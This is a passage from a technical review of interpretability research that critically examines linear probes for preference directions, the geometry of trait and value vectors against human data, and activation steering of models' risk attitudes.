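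The result holds across a range of settings. When the strength of the ridge penalty varied twentyfold, the correlation in Gemma stayed between 0.862 and 0.870. Three token positions around the end of the user's message gave correlations within 0.01 of one another, but averaging over the task's own tokens worked less well. Across layers, the correlation rose smoothly from about 0.6 at layer 2, then levelled off at about 0.83 between layers 26 and 35. Within the later layers, a probe trained at one layer also predicted utilities well from the activations at another. The network has done very little processing by layer 2, so much of the ranking is probably predictable from the words in the task.

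Gilg and colleagues tested how much the direction depends on the mix of tasks by removing one collection of tasks at a time, refitting the utilities from the remaining comparisons and retraining Gemma's probe at layer 32.

| Collection removed | Training tasks left (of 4,000) | Correlation with the original utilities | Cosine with the original probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 3,000 | 0.931 | 0.705 |
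| MATH | 2,996 | 0.935 | 0.748 |
| STRESS-TEST | 3,398 | 0.974 | 0.801 |
| WildChat | 3,001 | 0.945 | 0.830 |
| BailBench | 3,600 | 0.990 | 0.959 |

Two random directions in a space of 5,376 dimensions rarely have a cosine further than 0.03 from zero, so even a cosine of 0.705 is a strong resemblance. Removing BailBench, the collection with the most refusals, hardly changed the probe's direction, which suggests that the probe doesn't mainly detect that the model is about to refuse. But BailBench supplied only 400 of the 4,000 training tasks, and some requests in the other collections may provoke refusals too.

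### How a probe's accuracy can be inflated

*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) tests whether a model's activations reveal which of two replies a person preferred, so it concerns human preferences and not the model's own. The model is Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a "looped" transformer that runs the same 48 layers four times for every token. The data come from HH-RLHF, a public set of conversations in which a person chose between two final replies. The paper corrects two earlier versions. The first version reported accuracies of 95.2 and 84.5 per cent, and the corrected figures are about 65 and 61 per cent.

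The 95.2 per cent came from an "evaluator", a small neural network that reads the activations for both replies and outputs a score s(A, B), which is positive if it favours A, the reply shown first. In the original test, the preferred reply always came first. Kirin reran this test and got 94.9 per cent, but with the preferred reply second the accuracy fell to 19.2 per cent. In about three quarters of the pairs, the evaluator favoured whichever reply came first. The correction splits the score into two parts:

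s(A, B) = ½[s(A, B) − s(B, A)] + ½[s(A, B) + s(B, A)]

The first part reverses when the replies swap places, so it depends on their content. The second part stays the same and measures the advantage of coming first. Using only the first part, the evaluator picked the preferred reply in 64.7 per cent of pairs.

The 84.5 per cent accuracy came from a linear probe trained on the difference between the activations for the two replies. Kirin entered each pair in the data twice, once as the difference and once as its negative, then split the rows randomly between training and test. Many test rows were therefore training rows with the sign changed, and a linear probe with no constant term that classifies a row correctly also classifies its negative correctly. Splitting the data by pair lowered the accuracy to 56.5 per cent.

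That figure was too low. The software had shortened long conversations by cutting off the end, the only place where the two replies differ, and this made 615 of the 8,000 test pairs identical. The probe gave each of these pairs a score of zero, which counted as an error. After Kirin kept the ends and gave ties half credit, the accuracy was 60.6 per cent, or 61.5 per cent when the probe used only the last of the four loops. Simple rules such as picking the longer reply reached 52 to 53 per cent, so the activations contain a little information about human preferences.

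Kirin also withdrew a claim about how the model stores preference. The first version had argued that preference exists only as a comparison between two replies, partly because a probe that judged one reply at a time did far worse than chance (21.75 per cent). This was another effect of the random split. The two replies in a pair share a conversation but have opposite labels, so a probe that had trained on one of them tended to give the other the wrong label. In any case, a linear probe cannot settle the question, because

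w · (x_A − x_B) = w · x_A − w · x_B

For a linear probe, scoring the difference between two replies is the same as scoring each reply and subtracting. Comparing two small nonlinear networks could in principle distinguish the two methods. The network that took both replies as input together was right in 65.6 per cent of pairs, and the one that scored them separately was right in 64.9 per cent. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.0 to 1.4 points.

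Gilg and colleagues' design avoids the first two errors. The probe reads each task alone, so a task's position cannot affect its score, and the test tasks come from a separate round of choices. Reading each task alone also means that whatever the probe detects was present before any comparison. Their correlations aren't comparable with Kirin's accuracies. Each HH-RLHF pair contains two answers to the same request, while Gilg and colleagues' tasks range from algebra to fraud and are much easier to tell apart. A correlation also makes a probe look better than an accuracy does. In the earlier report, a probe with a correlation of 0.86 picked the task that Gemma would choose in 77 per cent of pairs.

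### Valuation or description

Gilg and colleagues call their direction evaluative, meaning it represents how favourable something is to the model in its current context. A descriptive representation, by contrast, records a property of the thing itself. In their example, a system could represent an ice cream as good, which is evaluative, or as cold, which is descriptive.

To find out how well a text's content alone predicts the utilities, they trained another probe on the same utilities, using vectors from Qwen3-Embedding-8B instead of the model's activations. Qwen3-Embedding-8B is a text encoder, which turns a text into a vector representing its content. It takes no part in the choices, so its vectors contain nothing specific to how Gemma or Qwen chooses. The probes on both models' own activations predicted the utilities better, and their lead grew on held-out topics. In the earlier report,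 which used a much smaller encoder, the correlations on held-out topics were 0.82 for Gemma's activations and 0.35 for the encoder.

That report also tested activations from Gemma's base version, which was trained to continue text but not to act as an assistant. They predicted the assistant's utilities on held-out topics at 0.63. The base version presumably lacks an assistant's settled preferences, so much of the information a probe uses must be general knowledge about tasks that the model has before assistant training. The assistant's own activations improved most on the base version's for harmful requests, security questions, mathematics and coding, which developers tend to concentrate on in later training.

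When a probe on a model's activations predicts its choices better than a probe on an encoder's vectors, the activations contain something about those choices that the encoder's vectors lack. This could be a valuation, or it could describe how the model relates to the task, such as how difficult the task is for that model. A better test keeps the task the same and changes what the model prefers.

In the earlier report, the researchers used 16 prompts, each telling Gemma that it loved or hated one of eight subjects, including cheese, cats and rainy weather. They tested it on six new tasks about each subject. For every task, they compared the change in how often Gemma chose it with the change in the probe's score. The two changes correlated at 0.95 on tasks about the subject named in the prompt, and Gilg and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen.

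The correlation of 0.95 is partly due to the experiment's design. Half the prompts make a subject more attractive and half make it less attractive, so the points fall into two clusters, and a readout that got only the sign right would correlate strongly. For example, if both changes were +1 for half the prompts and −1 for the other half, plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, they would correlate at 0.92, even though their sizes within each cluster would be unrelated.

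The harder versions are more convincing. When the prompt was about cheese and the task was a math problem about cheese, the correlation was 0.86. When the prompts set two tastes against each other ("You love cheese; you find math tedious"), it was 0.88. The earlier report also repeated the full set of pairwise choices under the 16 simple prompts. The new utilities correlated at only 0.11 with the original ones, but when the original probe was applied to activations recorded under the new prompts, its predictions correlated at 0.63 with the new utilities. A probe that detected only fixed properties of the tasks would still have predicted values close to the original utilities.

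The subtlest version changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography, replacing "You are fascinated by TED talks on AI" with a sentence calling such talks painfully dull. The probe ranked the matching task first out of 50 in 36 of 40 such comparisons in Gemma and in 26 of 28 in Qwen. Gilg and colleagues argue that a descriptive probe should miss such a small edit. That conclusion seems premature, because a sentence expressing enthusiasm for TED talks is close in meaning to a task about TED talks, and a good text encoder could register the link.

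Their own results show that the encoder can follow changes of this kind. Its scores for true and false statements swapped when the prompt instructed the model to lie. With no persona, it separated true from false statements, and Democratic from Republican ones, about as well as the models' own probes did. At the end of the user's message, it separated harmful from harmless requests better than those probes did.

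The encoder did fail one test that Gemma's probe passed. Gilg and colleagues paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics and wrote a compliant assistant reply into each conversation in advance. Gemma's probe scored the harmless version 4.52 points higher on average, but under a persona who delights in cruelty, it scored the harmful version 1.15 points higher. The encoder's gap narrowed from 3.23 points to 1.01 under that persona, but the harmless version still scored higher. Gemma's probe scores reversed only at the end of the assistant's reply. At the end of the user's message, and at both positions in Qwen, the gap narrowed under the evil persona but the harmless version still scored higher. The clearest evidence that the probe detects something an encoder cannot therefore comes from one model and one token position.

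Gilg and colleagues note that they trained the encoder's probe on the same utilities, so it may have learned some evaluative structure of its own. This is a fair explanation, but it means the encoder is not a purely descriptive baseline. Whether the model's probe matches the encoder's or beats it, the result doesn't settle what the model's direction represents. The tests with changing prompts show that the direction follows what the character in the current prompt would favour, but not whether the network has adopted that preference or only represents it as a fact about the character.

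### More than one preference direction

Gilg and colleagues claim that a preference direction exists, but not that it is unique. After removing it, they trained new probes, which worked well only on topics from their training data. They conclude that the original direction carries the general signal and that the directions found later reflect peculiarities of particular topics.

A network can have two directions that predict preferences but only one preference signal. In the earlier example, one coordinate is signal plus noise, x₁ = s + n, and the other is only the noise, x₂ = n. Let s be the utility, with variance 1, and n something unrelated, with variance 0.04. The best probe has the weights (1, −1) and outputs s exactly. If we remove its direction, only the perpendicular direction (1, 1) is left. A probe along it outputs s + 2n, whose correlation with the utility is 1/√(1 + 4 × 0.04)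 = 0.93, so two perpendicular probes predict the same signal well. If n has a variance of 4 on a new topic, the first probe is still perfect, but the second one's correlation falls to 1/√17, or 0.24. Gemma's later probes also worked on familiar topics and failed on new ones.

Other results are harder to reconcile with a single signal. Gilg and colleagues applied the first three probes to activations under about 20 other personas and compared the predictions with each persona's utilities. The first probe had a median correlation of 0.58 and the second 0.55. The third averaged about 0.50 on personas with positive interests but only 0.16 on those whose prompts reversed the usual preferences. They conclude that the shifts in preference between personas occupy at least two dimensions, which fits poorly with the view that every direction after the first encodes confounds. However, these correlations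 are hard to interpret alone, because a direction that ignored the persona would still predict its utilities fairly well if the persona's tastes resembled the default assistant's.

"The" preference direction is therefore the one that a particular procedure found first and that generalised best across topics. A preference factor that doesn't match it might still match another direction that predicts preferences, or a combination of several. A fair comparison would use all the predictive directions and report how much of the factor each one accounts for.

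### The valence-assent axis

Researchers can also find such a direction without fitting any utilities. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option" and asked whether it supported or opposed them. They chose 134 statements so that the two answers were roughly balanced, recorded the activations at the last token before the answer, and used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the activations varied most. At layer 28, this direction accounted for 26.3 per cent of the variance, and projections onto it correlated at 0.892 with the model's answers. No other component correlated with the answers above 0.3. When they asked for a rating from 0 to 9 instead, the entries of the new main direction correlated at 0.761 with those of the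 original.

Lu and colleagues call it the valence-assent axis because it seems to combine how good something is with whether the model agrees with it. They found separate axes for two other judgements, whether a word is positive or negative and whether a claim such as "'a' comes before 'b'" is right. Projections onto the valence-assent axis correlated at 0.964 with those onto the word axis and at 0.995 with those onto the claim axis, which they describe as near-perfect alignment.

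The axes themselves were much less alike, with entries that correlated at 0.556 for words and 0.640 for claims. Across the eight models that Lu and colleagues tested, which had 3 to 72 billion parameters, the correlations ranged from 0.74 to 0.999 for the projections and from 0.33 to 0.80 for the axes. Uneven variance in the activations can make the projections correlate more strongly than the axes, and so can the design of the test. The words are either positive or negative and the claims either right or wrong, so the activations fall into two groups, and any two directions that separate the groups cleanly will give highly correlated projections. The evidence supports a component shared by all three judgements and a part specific to each.

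It is less certain what the shared component represents. Gemma-2-9B got only 51 per cent of the alphabet questions right. Scores on the axis perfectly separated the claims it called "right" from those it called "wrong", but separated true claims from false ones at only 0.706, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The axis tracks the answer that the model is about to give, as expected at the last token before a one-word reply. In the two-way format, the letter A always stood for support, so even a direction for the letter A would have separated the statements. That is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the direction in the rating format was similar.

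Gilg and colleagues' probe comes from activations for tasks, with no request for a judgement, but it also separates true statements from false ones. On 500 true and 500 false statements about facts both models knew, the average scores differed by about 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.27 in Qwen. Steering along either the probe's direction or the valence-assent axis can also change a model's answers. The two directions may be parts of one general signal for approving or accepting. The two teams used different models, so their vectors can't be compared directly, but researchers could find the valence-assent axis in Gemma-3-27B and measure how strongly its readout correlates with the preference probe's. A high correlation would suggest that the probe partly measures how ready the model is to say yes to a request, a habit that also distorts models' answers to questionnaires.

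## Whether directions are arranged like the traits and values they stand for

A direction can predict a score for the wrong reason, for example because it tracks how ready the model is to say yes. A whole set of directions is less likely to be arranged correctly by accident, so the arrangement test compares the cosine between each pair of directions with an independent table of how closely the traits or values are related.

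Trait vectors overlap in ways that look sensible. *PERSONA* (2026) gives cosines of 0.75 between the vectors for calm and dependable, 0.64 for outgoing and careless, and −0.71 for calm and careless, and suggests that these cosines reflect stereotypes in the training text. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) found that directions for the Big Five traits overlap, and that forcing them all to be perpendicular made steering much weaker. But people can easily think of a reason for almost any cosine after seeing it, so the second table has to come from a source other than the cosines.

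### The Mantel test

The usual comparison is the Mantel test, which the statistician Nathan Mantel introduced in 1967. Here is an invented example with three traits.

| Pair of traits | Correlation between the traits in people | Cosine between the directions |
|---|---|---|
| Kind and helpful | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Kind and ruthless | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Helpful and ruthless | −0.4 | 0.1 |

The Mantel r is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two columns. The columns average −0.1 and 0.4, so the deviations from the average are 0.7, −0.4 and −0.3 in the first column and 0.4, −0.1 and −0.3 in the second. The products of the paired deviations add up to 0.41, and the squared deviations add up to 0.74 and 0.26, so r = 0.41 / √(0.74 × 0.26) ≈ 0.93.

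The Mantel r is high even though the direction for ruthlessness points slightly towards kindness instead of away from it. Adding a constant to a column or multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change a correlation, so the Mantel r shows whether the pattern of similarities matches, not whether the similarities have the right size or sign.

The standard formula for a p-value doesn't apply because each trait appears in two rows, so the rows are not independent. Researchers instead shuffle the trait labels in one table, recalculate r, and count how often it is at least as high as with the correct labels. Three traits have six possible orders, which give 0.98, 0.93, −0.16, −0.32, −0.66 and −0.78. The correct order gives the second highest value, so p is 2/6, and a Mantel r of 0.93 from three traits is no evidence. Sixteen traits have 120 pairs and about 21 trillion orders, of which researchers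 typically sample 10,000.

The three main studies that use such comparisons all measure similarity by the plain cosine or something equivalent. The examples with lopsided variance showed that a plain cosine can miss a relation that appears in the readouts, so a low Mantel r does not prove that the model fails to connect the traits.

### Human impressions of character

The largest comparison uses an online quiz in which volunteers rate fictional characters on scales such as cowardly to brave. Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, used 77 million ratings from 3.4 million volunteers to calculate how strongly the scales correlate across 2,000 characters. They then found a direction for each scale in the activations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each end of a scale, they prompted the model to play a character known for that trait and describe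 what it would do in ten everyday scenarios. The direction is the difference between the mean activations for the two ends.

Across 385 scales the Mantel r was 0.77, while shuffled tables gave values within about 0.01 of zero. Some of the agreement comes from near-synonyms, since any model that represents "kind" and "nice" as having the same meaning will get that pair right. After the researchers dropped all pairs within clusters of near-synonyms, r was still 0.71. Two components accounted for 59 per cent of the variance between the directions. One separated intellectually competent characters from foolish ones, and the other separated warm characters from cold ones. Psychologists found the same two dimensions in people's judgements of trait words in 1968.

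Some of the match between the human table and the model's table may come from the method. For each end of each scale, Geng and colleagues chose the five characters whom volunteers had rated most extreme. Only 877 characters filled these 3,850 places, so each served more than four scales on average. Scales that are correlated in people's ratings will often share characters, and therefore prompts, which would make their directions similar even if the model did not represent the traits as related. On the 220 scales where both versions worked, r was 0.78 with character names and 0.64 in a control without them, so most of the match remained without the names. The difference could come from shared characters or from better role-play, because the model often declined to act out a harmful trait without a character to play.

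Geng and colleagues also projected the activations for quoted lines from 256 other characters onto the directions. The median correlation between the resulting profiles and human ratings was 0.33, and the profiles that matched poorly were mostly of characters who talk differently from how they behave. The directions therefore work on text unlike the text that produced them. However, the study did not test a base model or steer with the directions. It also measured how the model represents people, and a model can encode that kind people are rarely cruel without its own choices following that pattern.

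### Students' questionnaires and the models' own answers

Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, compared the geometry with the models' answers. They tested base and instruction-tuned ("instruct") versions of Qwen 2.5 with 0.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters and Llama 3 with 1, 3 and 8 billion, 14 models in all. The human data came from 272 Taiwanese university students, who answered 114 questions in Traditional Chinese. The questions come from seven scales, which cover empathy, mood, peace of mind, the Big Five, views of the self, life satisfaction and loneliness, and are divided into 16 subscales. The students' scores give a correlation for each of the 120 pairs of subscales.

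To build the same table for each model, the researchers put one student's answers to one scale in the prompt and asked the model to answer the other scales as that student, repeating this for every student and scale. Then they fitted a line that predicts the model's correlations from the students'. A slope of 1 means that the model's correlations vary as much as the students' do. With a slope of 1.5, a difference of 0.2 between two of the students' correlations becomes a difference of 0.3 in the model's. The slope rose with model size, from 0.52 in the smallest instruct model to 1.53 in the largest, so larger models reproduced the students' pattern but exaggerated it.

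Part of the exaggeration may come from noise in the questionnaires, which weakens the correlations between people's scores. Correcting for this on the seven whole scales left slopes of 1.19 to 1.39 in models with at least 7 billion parameters. The same correction on all 16 subscales gave slopes of 0.62 to 0.92, which would mean no exaggeration. Hsu and colleagues distrust the second result because some subscales have only two questions, which makes their reliability hard to estimate. Excluding the less reliable subscales brings the slopes back above 1, but only five subscales (ten pairs) remain.

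The prompts used to find the directions contained answers to all 114 questions, with one subscale's answers set to the maximum or the minimum and the rest random. With each setting, the model replied to 20 open-ended questions, such as how it spends a weekend, under ten different sets of random answers. Each direction is the difference between the mean activations for the 200 "high" replies and the 200 "low" replies. For six of the models, the table shows the slopes of their own answers and of a probe.

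| Model | Mantel r, directions against students | Slope of the model's answers | Slope of probe predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B Instruct | 0.03 | 0.64 | 1.38 |
| Qwen 7B Instruct | 0.42 | 1.41 | 1.65 |
| Qwen 14B Instruct | 0.66 | 1.53 | 1.77 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | 0.37 | 1.35 | 1.70 |
| Qwen 14B Base | 0.13 | 1.28 | 1.70 |
| Llama 8B Base | −0.06 | 1.00 | 1.63 |

Only the larger instruct models have directions arranged like the students' traits, and no base model's match exceeds 0.14. The highest values are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose each model's layer after seeing which one matched best. At a fixed depth of 60 per cent of the layers, the match falls from 0.66 to 0.51 for Qwen 14B Instruct and from 0.42 to 0.29 for Qwen 7B Instruct. Similar wording in the questions explains almost none of the match. The near-zero values in small models are hard to interpret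 because their directions were unreliable, with two halves of the data giving rather different ones.

Across all 14 models, the Mantel r correlates with the slope of the answers at 0.68 (p = 0.008), so models whose directions better match the students' traits also tend to give answers in which the traits correlate more strongly. The correlation is 0.69 after controlling for model size, and 0.55 after controlling for instruction tuning as well. Fourteen models from two families are a small sample, and resampling them gives a range of 0.19 to 0.87. The correlation is 0.90 among the instruct models but only 0.17 among the base models. Qwen 14B Base exaggerates the correlations between traits even though its directions hardly match the students' traits, so a model doesn't need that match, at least as this method measures it, to produce the behaviour.

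The base models' activations contain information about how traits are related. In nine models, Hsu and colleagues recorded the activation just before each answer, trained ridge probes to predict the answers, and computed another table of correlations from the predictions. The probe slopes ranged only from 1.38 to 1.77, while the slopes of the models' answers ranged from 0.52 to 1.53. The researchers call this gap "readout attenuation". It suggests that small models encode strong relations between traits but express them only weakly in their answers.

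A synthetic control showed that the probe itself creates some of the gap. The researchers simulated 272 students from the human correlation table, spread their 16 scores over hundreds or thousands of random coordinates, added noise and ran the same probes. The correct slope was 1, but the probes gave about 1.05 when the signal was ten times stronger than the noise and about 1.5 when it was ten times weaker. This is probably because ridge regression on noisy data relies on the strongest shared components of the activations, which makes the predictions for different traits too similar. Subtracting an estimate of this inflation leaves between −0.09 and 0.66, depending on the model. The adjusted slopes still correlate with the slopes of the answers at 0.88, but the correction is rough because the noise estimate came from a different analysis.

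Rounding matters even more. The models answer in whole numbers, but the probes predict fractions. When Hsu and colleagues rounded the predictions, the average probe slope fell from 1.60 to 0.71, going from above to below the 1.01 average for the models' own answers. I therefore put little weight on the size of the gap, or on the idea that small models represent more than their answers show.

The probe tables also matched the students' pattern well in base models, with a Mantel r of 0.82 for both Llama 8B Base and Qwen 14B Base. This is weaker evidence of an internal arrangement than it looks, because a probe could recover the correlations between students from the real student's answers in each prompt. In the synthetic control, randomly mixing the scores was enough to produce a match of at least 0.97.

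Hsu and colleagues also tried steering. For each subscale, they added a probe direction to the activation at the last token and measured how the expected answers to all 16 subscales changed. Some directions push every answer up, and some questions are easy to move, so they subtracted the average of each row and column before comparing the result with the students' table. In one run on Llama 8B Instruct, the correlation was 0.28 (p = 0.009). A run with difference-in-means directions, the kind used for the geometry, gave 0.14 (p = 0.216) and used only nine directions because the rest were too unreliable. The strongest effects came from Llama 3B Instruct and Qwen 3B Instruct, whose directions showed almost no matching geometry. Hsu and colleagues call the steering exploratory and don't claim that the models use these directions to answer.

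### Twenty values on a circle

Schwartz's theory allows a comparison without any human questionnaire data, because it specifies how values should relate. Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, used a version with 20 values, from self-direction and stimulation through power, security and tradition to benevolence and universalism. Neighbours on the circle are 18° apart, so the expected similarity between values b and b′ is

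T(b, b′) = cos(18° × k)

where k is the number of steps between them by the shorter way round. Neighbouring values get 0.95, values a quarter of the circle apart get 0, and opposite values get −1.

For each value, the researchers sampled 200 questions, each with one written answer that expressed the value and one that was neutral. Seven steering methods each used these to produce 20 directions, one per value. The researchers subtracted the average of the 20 directions before calculating cosines, which removes anything the directions all share, such as the difference between expressing some value and expressing none. They compared the 190 pairwise cosines with T by Spearman correlation, which uses only the rank order. The table shows their results for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, and its last column shows how much more often the base model chose the value-expressing answer out of two when steered.

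| Method | How it finds the direction | Base | Instruct | Gain from steering (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAS | Activation contrast, in sparse features | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.0 |
| CAA | Difference in means | 0.46 | 0.24 | 11.7 |
| SphericalSteer | Difference in means, applied as a rotation | 0.40 | 0.20 | 9.4 |
| ODESteer | Classifier on activations | 0.27 | 0.21 | 9.7 |
| BiPO | Optimised on outputs | 0.12 | −0.01 | 8.9 |
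| OPT | Optimised on outputs | 0.11 | 0.06 | 9.6 |
| COLD-Steer | Approximates a training step on outputs | 0.03 | −0.06 | 5.5 |
| No steering | Mean activation for each value | 0.22 | 0.13 | – |

Vectors taken from contrasts between activations partly reproduce the circle. Vectors optimised on the model's outputs do not, although most of them steer Qwen about as well, so a good arrangement isn't necessary for steering one value. This fits the argument that many different vectors have nearly the same effect on the output. An optimiser can return any of them, and nothing in its objective favours the one near the directions for related values, whereas activation contrasts reflect whatever arrangement the activations have. Methods with a better arrangement did have more predictable effects on the other values. On Llama-3.1-8B the optimised vectors lacked the arrangement and also steered less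 well, with gains of 6 to 8 points against 18 to 20 for SAS, CAA and SphericalSteer.

How much trait directions overlap also depends on the statistical method used to find them. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found little overlap between Big Five directions fitted by regression, whereas difference-in-means vectors for traits often overlap heavily. Regression gives less weight to high-variance coordinates, which several traits may share, so it can remove the overlaps used to test whether directions are arranged like the traits.

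A correlation of 0.5 leaves most of the variation unexplained, but human questionnaires also recover the circle only approximately. Abootorabi and colleagues report p-values as low as 10⁻¹³, but these treat the 190 pairs as independent even though they come from only 20 values. A test that shuffles the labels would be more appropriate, although a correlation this size would probably still be significant. The paper also gives two figures for difference-in-means vectors in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.37 and 0.50, without explaining the discrepancy, so differences of about 0.1 between models may mean little.

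Some of the match could also come from how the data was labeled. Annotators often assigned several values to the same argument, so values they assigned together would share examples and get similar directions. In a subset where about half the examples had a single label, the correlation for difference-in-means vectors in Qwen3.5-9B fell from 0.46 to 0.32, and the baseline without steering fell from 0.22 to 0.12. Paraphrasing every question and answer made no difference, so the result doesn't depend on particular words.

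The match improved with model size, from 0.25 in the smallest Qwen3.5 model (0.8 billion parameters) to 0.46 in the 9-billion one, and from 0.13 in the 1-billion version of Google's Gemma-3 to 0.41 in the 12-billion one. But it doesn't depend only on ability, because Gemma-4-31B is much stronger than Qwen3.5-4B and scored slightly lower, at 0.38.

### Base models against instruction-tuned ones

The two studies report opposite results for instruction tuning. Hsu and colleagues find a human-like arrangement in instruct models and almost none in base models. For every method in the table, Abootorabi and colleagues find that this arrangement is weaker after instruction tuning. If the arrangement of traits and values were a stable property of a model family, at most one of these findings could be right.

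The two studies differ in what they measure (students' personality scores in one case, a theory of values in the other). Their results also differ for the same networks, so how organised a network looks depends on the method. For the Qwen2.5-14B base model, Hsu and colleagues got 0.13 and Abootorabi and colleagues got 0.31. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the figures are at most 0.14 and 0.24.

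The most likely cause is how each study produces the contrast. Abootorabi and colleagues record activations while the model reads finished answers that do or don't express a value. Hsu and colleagues give the model a list of 114 numerical answers and have it write replies as the person described. Instruct models are trained to follow such descriptions, but a base model may stop following one after a sentence, and its "high" and "low" replies would then hardly differ. The directions would be mostly noise, and their cosines would not match how the traits are related, even if the model represented the traits well. Probes succeeded in base models, which is consistent with this explanation because they used activations from right after the prompt, before the model had written anything.

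Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) report similar results in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*. They found directions for five moral concerns (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity) by having models read short scenarios, much as Abootorabi and colleagues had models read answers. They compared seven pairs of base and instruct models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The directions' arrangement was already present in the base models, and later training changed it selectively, in ways that varied by family. Methods that have models read text thus seem to find structure in base models, while Hsu and colleagues' method, which depends on role-play, does not.

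This explains the weak results for base models in one study but not the weaker result for the instruct model in the other. The instruct result comes from a single pair, Qwen3.5-9B and its instruct version. Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, found that instruction tuning made the geometry of emotions sharper in Llama-3-8B and less sharp in Gemma-2-9B, so one pair is a poor guide to the rest. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) recovered much of Schwartz's circle of values from axes shared by prompted and unprompted responses, in models that include Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so instruction tuning doesn't erase the circle.

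Both effects may be real. Training a model as an assistant could make it better at playing a described person, which would sharpen directions found through role-play. The same training also gives the model a particular set of values, which might make it treat texts expressing different values more alike and so blur directions found through reading. Nobody has tested this. A test could use both methods on the same pair of models, such as Qwen2.5-14B and its instruct version, and compare each set of directions with both yardsticks. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) proposes the same kind of matched comparison for emotions, because comparisons so far have often failed to separate the effects of instruction tuning from differences in model family and developer.

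### Human yardsticks

Every table of expected similarities so far has come from people's ratings and questionnaires or from a theory about people. A match with such a table shows that the model has learned how traits and values go together in people, which helps it predict text, but it isn't evidence about the model's own preferences. A model could match the table without having any preferences of its own, or have strong preferences and not match because its values go together differently than people's do.

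A standard based on humans can also be wrong for the model. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) compared the value and trait profiles that models get from questionnaires with profiles measured separately. The two agreed only partly, and instruction tuning didn't reliably improve the agreement. Across four pairs of models, the average rank correlation went from 0.32 to 0.34 for values and from 0.53 to 0.28 for traits after tuning.

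Hsu and colleagues came closest to using a model's own behaviour. They compared the correlations between seven scales in a probe's predictions with the correlations between the same scales in the model's answers. The agreement was 0.94 in Llama 8B Instruct and 0.84 in Qwen 14B Base. But the models were answering as students, and the comparison used the probe's predictions instead of the cosines between directions.

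A test of preferences would replace the human table with one estimated from the model's pairwise choices. Principal components, which Gilg and colleagues used for Gemma's preferences, would not work because they are uncorrelated by construction, which leaves no pattern to match. Researchers could instead score a set of values, such as Schwartz's, from the model's choices in each context, correlate the scores across contexts, and compare the correlations with the cosines between the value vectors. Sixteen contexts would be too few, because the standard error of each correlation would be about 0.26. Fifty would reduce it to about 0.14 but require collecting many more choices. This test would compare two descriptions of the same model, which none of the three main studies does directly.

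## Whether steering along a direction moves the measured preference

Directions can be arranged like the traits they represent even if the language model never uses them to choose. Steering tests whether a direction affects choices. In the full version of the test, researchers estimate a parameter from many choices, steer the language model along the direction, and estimate the parameter again from new choices. They also check that the choice model still describes the answers, because the new estimate means little if those answers no longer reflect any preference.

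Few experiments test whether steering changes a model's factor score. The closest ones measure parameters from economics, such as risk aversion, patience and dislike of unequal shares. Such a parameter resembles a factor score because one number accounts for a model's answers to many questions. But each study estimates its parameter from one type of task, and none recalculates the score of a factor estimated across many contexts.

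### Risk aversion under emotion vectors

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) come closest to the full test in *Sparks of Rationality*. They steered small open-weight models along directions for emotions such as fear and sadness, then re-estimated the models' attitudes to risk. They found the directions with probes that separate emotional text from neutral text, and added them at every token. Most of their results are for Qwen3-4B, but they also tested Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B and Llama 3.1.

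The basic question offers a sure sum S or a gamble that pays G with probability p and otherwise nothing. Tak and colleagues describe the model's choices by

ΔU = w(p)·G^ρ − S^ρ, with P(gamble) = σ(τ·ΔU + b)

where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The curvature ρ describes how the model values money. If ρ is 1, $100 is worth exactly twice as much as $50, and if ρ is below 1 it is worth less than twice as much, which makes a model risk averse. The function w(p) is the weight that the model gives to a stated probability, τ is how sharply the choices respond to ΔU, and b is a constant lean towards gambling. For the weights they use

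w(p) = exp[−β(−ln p)^α]

which equals p when α and β are both 1.

Without steering, Qwen3-4B chose almost exactly by expected value (the prize times its probability), and ρ was close to 1. Steering with the fear vector lowered ρ below 1, and stronger steering lowered it further. Tak and colleagues mostly plot the fitted curves instead of listing the values, so the direction of the change is clearer than its size. The fear vector also changed w(p), so that the model underweighted small and moderate probabilities but weighted large ones close to their stated values.

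These look like two effects, but they could be one. Let S* be the sure sum that the model finds exactly as good as the gamble. Then S*^ρ = w(p)·G^ρ, and so

S*/G = w(p)^(1/ρ) = exp[−(β/ρ)(−ln p)^α]

Only the ratio β/ρ appears in this formula, so lowering ρ from 1 to 0.7 has the same effect on S* as raising β from 1 to 1.43. Either change makes a 50 per cent chance of $100 worth $37 instead of $50. A 30 per cent chance loses 40 per cent of its value and a 90 per cent chance loses only 4 per cent, the same pattern Tak and colleagues found in w(p). The fear vector made gambles less attractive in their experiment, but the results don't show whether it changed how the model values money or how it treats probabilities. Gambles with two non-zero prizes could separate these effects.

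In a test with losses, the model could accept or reject a coin flip that won G or lost L, with both amounts between $5 and $14. Loss aversion, λ, is the possible gain the model requires per dollar of possible loss. Unsteered, Qwen3-4B had a λ of about 1. Steering with the fear vector mainly added a fixed amount to the gain the model required before accepting any loss, which Tak and colleagues compare to an entry fee. A $3 fee adds $3 to the required gain whether the loss is $5 or $14, while a higher λ would add more for the larger loss. Either change would make the model reject more gambles, so the rejection rate alone would not distinguish them.

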